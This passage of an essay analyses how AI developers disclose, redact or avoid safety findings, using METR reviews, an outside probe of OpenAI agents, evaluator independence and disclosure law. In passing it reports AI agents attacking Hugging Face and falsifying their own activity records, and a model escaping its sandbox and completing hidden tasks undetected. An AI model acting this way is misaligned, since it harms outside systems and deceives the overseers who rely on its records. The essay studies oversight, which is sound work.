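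Companies can also respond to criticism before the public sees it. Anthropic revised its Opus 4.6 report after reading METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. This is how a review should work, but readers who saw only the final version might think Anthropic had got these points right on its own. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions and recommended the earlier review because it assessed Anthropic's original report.

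Other companies have agreed to a similar process. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that it had noted in the text any redactions important to its conclusions. Since all four companies took part, METR could in principle notice if one claimed secrecy for a fact that another was willing to publish. That would help with the consistency test, although METR would need permission to point out the difference.

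These reviews remain optional. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not, according to Zvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in outside reviewers after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the review in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. OpenAI did not pay them, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models to analyze the records.

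OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the records the three researchers read dated from July 7 or later. They had seven questions to answer, mostly about what the agents did and why. One, which OpenAI had requested, was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behavior. That question was worth asking, but it was also the one most likely to shift some of the blame away from the company.

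The agreement also barred the researchers from investigating whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behavior arose during training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were adequate. They also couldn't examine a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had already described that breach publicly at Black Hat, a security conference, but outsiders had to rely on the company's account.

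OpenAI had planned for the researchers to spend two days in its offices. They spent six, over three visits, because the first records were incomplete.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Share of relevant activity covered |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | Unknown at the time |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | Roughly 30% |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

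The researchers found the gap with a method that could be useful at other companies. Besides the transcripts, they had a separate file of messages the agents had sent each other. They took a random sample of these messages and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. In the data from the second visit, they could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample, confirmed that most of the activity was missing, and invited the researchers back to see more. In the final data, the researchers traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent whose transcript they had.

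Like the FDA's list of drug trials, the message file showed what should have been in the collection. Without it, the researchers might have thought the 285 transcripts were nearly complete. The missing records also mattered, because the researchers didn't learn until their third visit that some agents had falsified small parts of their own activity records.

We can't infer that OpenAI had been hiding this. It had chosen the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which is a sensible way to start an investigation. On August 3 the researchers proposed that OpenAI collect a more complete set, but offered to publish with the existing data if they could describe its limits. OpenAI accepted because collecting the rest would take much longer. Nine days later, it volunteered to provide more.

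### Who edited the report on Hugging Face?

OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues describe the scope and general terms of their work, but could remove any other information that wasn't already public. They state at the top of their report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions "except where explicitly noted".

This statement addresses whether the redactions were material, not whether OpenAI had good reasons for them. It would still be true if OpenAI had removed an embarrassing detail that had no effect on the conclusions. Readers also have to trust the researchers' judgment of what was important.

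OpenAI, citing intellectual property, let the researchers publish only 30 of the more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning that they had quoted in their private draft. Although it is hard to see how 30 quotations could be safe if 100 would expose a trade secret, the limit looks more reasonable because the researchers chose which 30 to publish and paraphrased some others. A company trying to hide the most embarrassing passages would have wanted to make that choice itself.

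OpenAI also commented on drafts throughout August. In response, the researchers made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They admitted in a footnote that they had worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this had affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

Critics objected that the team was too small, that the scope was too narrow, and that a report OpenAI could redact wasn't independent. They pointed out that METR and Redwood would need OpenAI's goodwill to investigate the next incident. Some argued that the researchers should have publicly withdrawn if they couldn't examine how the agents' cooperation began. Critics also disliked how heavily the researchers relied on an OpenAI model to read the transcripts, since copies of that model had taken part in the incident.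 The researchers had themselves warned that the model might describe the agents too charitably.

Wijk and colleagues said they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions despite these tradeoffs. They praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and supplying more data when asked, and thought the investigation set a strong precedent. Others noted that OpenAI had let Wijk's team return twice.

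The critics are right that this was not a fully independent investigation. Still, the footnote is a good reason to trust the researchers' honesty, because nobody made them admit that they had considered OpenAI's feelings. Readers can't tell which sentences they softened. Kunda's work suggests that the researchers might not know either, if wanting to be invited back made OpenAI's suggested edits seem more reasonable.

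The researchers could run only a limited version of the outcome test. They read over a thousand unredacted transcripts and knew what OpenAI had removed from their report, so they could say that no important finding had been removed without a mention. They couldn't run the symmetry test, because they studied a single alarming incident and had no reassuring findings to compare it with. They could do little to test OpenAI's consistency, because its decisions about what to publish were outside the investigation's scope.

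### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon agreed that they should have "editorial independence". Both promises were about embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees.

Reuters reported the next month that both companies had been seeking significant control over what such evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies were still seeking strict control on October 5. By October 8, one of the sources said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. They were discussing whether employees should watch the evaluators work, and whether to bar anyone from being embedded at two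 companies at once.

Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

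OpenAI's reply is fairly consistent with its September promise, since it had said from the start that companies should be able to protect sensitive information. Anthropic's is harder to reconcile with Amodei's words, because the right to approve a report is a form of editorial control. The company might reasonably worry that an inexperienced evaluator would publish a mistake or a secret, but it could deal with both by correcting facts and redacting passages, without the power to stop the whole report.

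Anthropic has named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. It was still working out what Faculty could see and how Faculty would report. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, it could prevent Faculty from publishing an unfavorable report.

Even a narrow right to redact can cause disputes. Another person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. The compute estimate METR saw in 2025 was an example. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, said evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter asking that evaluators control their own findings and be protected from retaliation.

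### What an embedded evaluator could publish

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, set out four options for what the public could learn from an embedded assessment:

1. Nothing.
2. That the assessment took place.
3. A summary of the findings.
4. A detailed report.

Under the first option, outsiders wouldn't know there was anything to ask about. Under the second, they would know that findings existed and could draw conclusions from a company's silence, but they couldn't run any of the three tests. A summary could include the results of tests the evaluator had run, and a detailed report could also include enough evidence for readers to check those results.

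Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The company would see each report first and have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the company couldn't remove findings merely because they were unfavorable. The evaluator would also say whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions. METR had a similar arrangement at OpenAI, but with looser limits on what the company could remove.

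This is the only arrangement described so far that could support all three tests. The proposal would give evaluators access to incident logs and the company's own test results. An evaluator could therefore compile the full list of findings, which outsiders lack, and run the symmetry and outcome tests on it. She could report, for example, without describing the undisclosed incidents, that a company had recorded 40 serious incidents in a quarter and disclosed nine.

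The proposal would also help with the consistency test, because a company that refused an evaluator's request for information would have to explain why. Over a year, the evaluator could collect these explanations and compare them with each other and with the company's publications.

But evaluators would have to be asked to do this work, and it isn't among the three subjects that Charnock and colleagues consider essential: how a company monitors its internal AI agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models behave as intended. An evaluator could examine all three thoroughly without asking why the press office held back a particular result.

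### What California requires

California's SB 53 gives outsiders less access, but they don't need a developer's invitation. A developer that redacts a safety document the law requires it to publish must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the information being protected.

When a developer states its reason for withholding a passage, anyone can start the consistency test by comparing that reason with the developer's other publications, such as announcements to investors. Checking whether the reason is accurate requires access to the passage itself. METR had that access when it found no intellectual property in a passage that Anthropic had labeled as intellectual property.

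Developers must keep the unredacted text for five years, which preserves the evidence for an outcome test, but the law doesn't appoint an independent reviewer to run one. A court or the state's attorney general might obtain the text during an investigation. Otherwise, perhaps no outsider will ever read it. The law also doesn't create a complete list of findings, so outsiders can't use the law to run the symmetry test.

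Illinois might provide regular outside review of withheld material. Charnock and colleagues note that the state's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. The auditor would be well placed to compare the redacted documents with the originals if the state made that part of the job.

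## Could a self-serving firm pass these tests, and does motive matter?

A self-serving firm could pass all three tests by choosing not to run safety evaluations that might produce bad news. An auditor who compared every redacted document with its original would still miss an evaluation that the firm had decided not to run. The firm could also pass by admitting only small faults, or by publishing alarming news that helps sell its products.

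### Choosing not to know

The invented laboratory could pass all three tests if its managers suspected that the old poison filter failed and made sure nobody tested it. The laboratory would then have no alarming finding to withhold, no secrecy to justify, and no document for an outsider to read. Meanwhile, people would go on using a chatbot with a broken filter.

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) studied how people behave when they can avoid this kind of knowledge. In the basic version of the experiment, a person could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. Most people chose the fair split, according to Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006).

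In another version, the chooser still knew that one option paid her $6 and the other $5, but not which was better for the stranger. The two possibilities were equally likely, and she could find out for free by clicking a button. Many people didn't click, and fair behavior became less common. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed this result in a double-blind experiment designed to rule out other explanations, reported in *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness? A comment*.

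Ignorance makes the selfish choice look blameless, because if the chooser doesn't click, both options give the stranger $3 on average and she may as well take the $6. If she clicked and always picked the option that paid the stranger $5, the stranger would get $2 more on average, and the chooser would lose a dollar half the time, or 50 cents on average.

Unlike the button, a real safety test takes time and money, so a firm can have honest reasons for skipping one. To tell honest reasons from self-serving ones, an investigator needs to know which tests the firm could have run. She could ask the firm for every study that staff proposed and managers turned down, with the dates and reasons. She could also ask outside experts what a careful developer would test before releasing such a model, without telling them what this firm had tested.

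She could then have someone run a random sample of the skipped tests. Suppose one in ten of the tests the firm ran had alarming results, but six of the ten skipped tests in the sample do. If the skipped tests were no more likely to go badly than the others, this would happen only about once in 7,000 tries. The managers may have guessed which tests would go badly and skipped them. But experts also tend to suggest tests of what worries them most, so the investigator should compare skipped tests with completed tests of similar dangers.

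### Anthropic and the British testers

A firm can also avoid learning something by turning away an outside tester. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers, usually before release. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1, a powerful new model offered only to approved partners.

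With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had recently published a report on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by the previous version, Mythos 5. A suspicious reader could conclude that Anthropic was avoiding a tester that had embarrassed it.

Anthropic's explanation was that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, also told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had the model. If so, Anthropic hadn't singled AISI out, but this doesn't explain why it kept a safety tester waiting along with its foreign customers. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI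 no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic told AISI about the restriction but not the reason for it.

Politico reported a likely reason later that month. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An unnamed official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had reason to be careful, because in June the government had temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic restored access first for a set of US organizations, with the government's approval.

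However, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, at about the time Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. If the policy covered every new model, OpenAI must have had permission or ignored the policy. Alternatively, the White House may have made its request only later in September, in which case Anthropic wasn't following the request when it launched Mythos 5.1. A dated copy of the request would help settle this.

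Anthropic did let other outsiders test the model. METR says in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) that it had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1. Contractors also attacked the safeguards on Fable 5.1, the version for the general public, one of them for about 74 hours. METR's work concerned the model's ability to do AI research, so neither effort could replace further work by AISI on unsanctioned behavior. But *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reports that on September 9 Anthropic also promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI. A firm trying to stay ignorant would be unlikely to do that, so pressure from the White House seems a better explanation for the lack of further AISI testing.

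The White House reversed its policy in October. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but didn't list them all. If Anthropic now gives AISI its restricted models promptly, its explanation will be more believable. If it gives another reason not to, it will be more reasonable to suspect that it is avoiding AISI.

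### Admitting small faults

A firm can also publish minor bad news so that people trust it when it says nothing about worse problems. Suppose it has 20 alarming findings and 20 reassuring ones, none of them hazardous to publish. Five of the alarming findings are serious and 15 are minor. The firm withholds the five serious findings and five unimportant reassuring ones, and publishes the rest. It has withheld 25 percent of each kind, so its disclosure gap is zero and it passes the symmetry test.

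An investigator can catch this by having people rate how alarming each finding is before they learn which ones the laboratory published. She would then see that the laboratory had withheld all five serious findings and none of the minor ones. If it had withheld five alarming findings at random, the chance of withholding exactly those five would have been 1 in 15,504.

Outsiders who see only the published findings can at least give a firm less credit for admitting minor problems than for admitting serious ones. Suppose an honest firm publishes 95 percent of its alarming findings, whether minor or serious, while a self-serving firm publishes 90 percent of the minor ones but only 20 percent of the serious ones. Each published minor finding is then only weak evidence of honesty. Fifteen of them together give a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 in favor of honesty, compared with 4.75 for a single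 serious finding.

While testing Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and said it was reporting it "for transparency". Anthropic also made more serious admissions. It reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and among the best it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic had also recently raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Without these admissions, the sandbox report would look like a token disclosure, but outsiders still can't tell whether Anthropic withheld something worse.

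### Alarming news as advertising

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and let only a handful of organizations use it, because it considered the model too disruptive for any existing safeguards. A warning that a model is too good at hacking also advertises it, and critics called the limited release marketing, as some had when OpenAI withheld GPT-2.

Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, less than three months later. This doesn't show that the original warning was insincere, though it seemed to strengthen the critics' case, because the public still didn't have the ability that Anthropic had restricted in April. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 came with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure. Anthropic limited Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards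 lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. When its filters flag a request to Fable 5.1, Anthropic usually passes the request to an older model, and it concluded that the public version was no better at hacking than that older model.

Anthropic used the danger to promote its products. In the announcement explaining Fable 5's safeguards, it also claimed that Mythos 5 had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". Such a claim can be advertising and still be true, so the extra check is to ask people who don't sell the model how capable it is.

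Outside evidence partly supports Anthropic. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company's June models came top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking of AI models, and of cybersecurity evaluations. The US government also thought the June models powerful enough to keep from foreigners, though Anthropic's warnings may have influenced officials. METR was more skeptical about Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive, which METR suspected was too high. Anthropic estimated a much smaller effect on its overall progress, less than a doubling.

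Even if an alarming finding is true, a firm shouldn't get much credit for publishing it when the finding also advertises the firm's product. In the earlier example, a firm published eight of its ten harmless alarming findings and withheld two, which was 1.6 times as likely from a self-serving firm as from an honest one. Now suppose that four of the eight showed how powerful its models were. A self-serving firm would publish those as readily as an honest one, so they aren't evidence of its motive either way. If we leave them out, the likelihood ratio rises from 1.6 to about 10.

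An investigator should therefore separate alarming findings that make a model look powerful from those that make it look faulty. Anthropic published both kinds about Mythos 5.1. The model wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts in a test on an old version of Firefox, which is frightening but also impressive. It also responded safely to 94.67 percent of harmful requests when used without Anthropic's usual instructions, down from 97.09 percent for Mythos 5. Advertising can't explain why Anthropic published that decline, because it would impress no customer and Anthropic already knew from the hostile coverage of its blackmail results that candor about faults could hurt it.

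### When nobody means to hide anything

A safety finding may need approval from the researchers' manager, the security team, a lawyer and the press office before a company publishes it. These people can have different motives, and they may not know why the others objected.

Sharing a decision can also make people more selfish. In another version of the experiment by Dana and colleagues, two people chose for the pair, and the stranger got only $1 if both picked the selfish option. Marginal Revolution reports that each was much more likely to pick it than someone deciding alone. Each could tell himself that the other might still prevent the unfair result. A lawyer who signs off on withholding a finding can likewise assume that the head of safety would object if it were important. Spiekermann points out in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that a biased belief is also much easier to keep when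 all one's peers share it.

Small biases add up when several people have to approve a finding. Suppose four reviewers each independently approve 98 percent of reassuring findings and 90 percent of alarming ones. The company will publish about 92 percent of its reassuring findings but only 66 percent of its alarming ones, a disclosure gap of about 27 percentage points. A reviewer who sees 20 alarming findings a year would stop about two, and could probably defend both decisions. The lawyer worries about a lawsuit, the press officer about another bad headline, and the scientist about the sample size. None of them has decided to hide bad news, and they won't know how much of it the company is hiding unless somebody counts.

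An investigator with a complete list of findings could use the symmetry test to detect this gap as well as if a single executive had ordered it. She could use the outcome test to show that much of the withheld material was harmless. To prove that someone meant to deceive the public, she would also need to know what particular people believed when they made their decisions. They may not have written down those beliefs, or may have done so with investigators in mind. If one reviewer was cynical and three were sincere, the company may not have had a single reason for withholding a finding.

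American employment law deals with a similar problem by not always requiring proof of intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma or passing test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more black workers than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they were related to doing the jobs well. The Court held that good intentions didn't excuse the requirements.

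An investigator can learn more about intent by telling the managers about the gap and seeing what they do. They might appoint someone to argue for publishing each alarming finding, or require the same evidence for good and bad results. If they change nothing and have no good reason for the gap, they can no longer call it an accident.

### Does the reason for secrecy matter?

In *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, a review of T. M. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008), the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only to get good publicity. Gibbard says the tyrant does what morality demands, but not for the reasons that demand it. Scanlon distinguishes whether an act is permissible from its meaning, which is what the agent's willingness to act that way signifies for other people. The agent's reasons affect an act's meaning but usually not whether it is permissible.

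Suppose the laboratory withholds the prompts that beat its old filter only because it fears for its share price. If the prompts really would help poisoners, the laboratory is right to withhold them, and it would be wrong to publish them just to prove its good faith. But it still has a duty to tell the school that uses its chatbot that the filter fails. It would have this duty even if its managers sincerely but wrongly believed the news was dangerous.

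Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's reasons ever affect whether an act is permissible. In a review also titled *Moral Dimensions*, Grover says Scanlon thinks they "rarely" do. In a doctoral dissertation, Markoč (2016) argues that intentions never in themselves make an act permitted or forbidden. But if a firm has promised to withhold findings only when they are hazardous, withholding one to avoid embarrassment may break that promise. A firm that offers a pretext has also lied, even if it was right to keep the secret, while a firm that offers a rationalization hasn't.

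If Scanlon is right, a regulator can do much of its job without knowing anyone's motive. It can require firms to publish safety test results except where publication would be hazardous, and have an independent reviewer check the exceptions by assessing what harm the withheld prompts could do.

Motive still matters when we decide whom to blame. Scanlon agrees, because he thinks blame is a response to an act's meaning. The managers who knowingly used poisoners as an excuse showed they were willing to mislead the people who depend on them, while those who misjudged the danger may only have been careless. We could reasonably want the first group dismissed and the second better advised.

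Motive also affects how far we should trust the firm the next time it says a finding is too dangerous to publish. Suppose that 30 percent of a firm's alarming findings are hazardous. If the firm is honest, it might withhold 90 percent of those as hazardous, along with 5 percent of the harmless ones by mistake. Its hazard claims would then be right about 89 percent of the time. A self-serving firm might withhold the same 90 percent but also 40 percent of the harmless ones, and its claims would be right only about 49 percent of the time. Even if both firms have just withheld something truly dangerous, we should trust the honest firm's next claim more.

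A firm with a biased review process but no bad intentions could have the same 49 percent record as a cynical firm, and its next claim would deserve no more trust. But the two would probably behave differently once someone showed them the figures. The well-meaning firm would have a reason to fix its process, while the cynical one might look for an excuse that was harder to check.

Anthropic asked for this kind of trust in September 2026. It said its internal measures didn't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its research, but it had redacted many of those measures from its public risk report as too sensitive. Readers can't check the redacted measures. METR agreed with most of Anthropic's earlier redactions, which is a good record, but it comes from only two reports.
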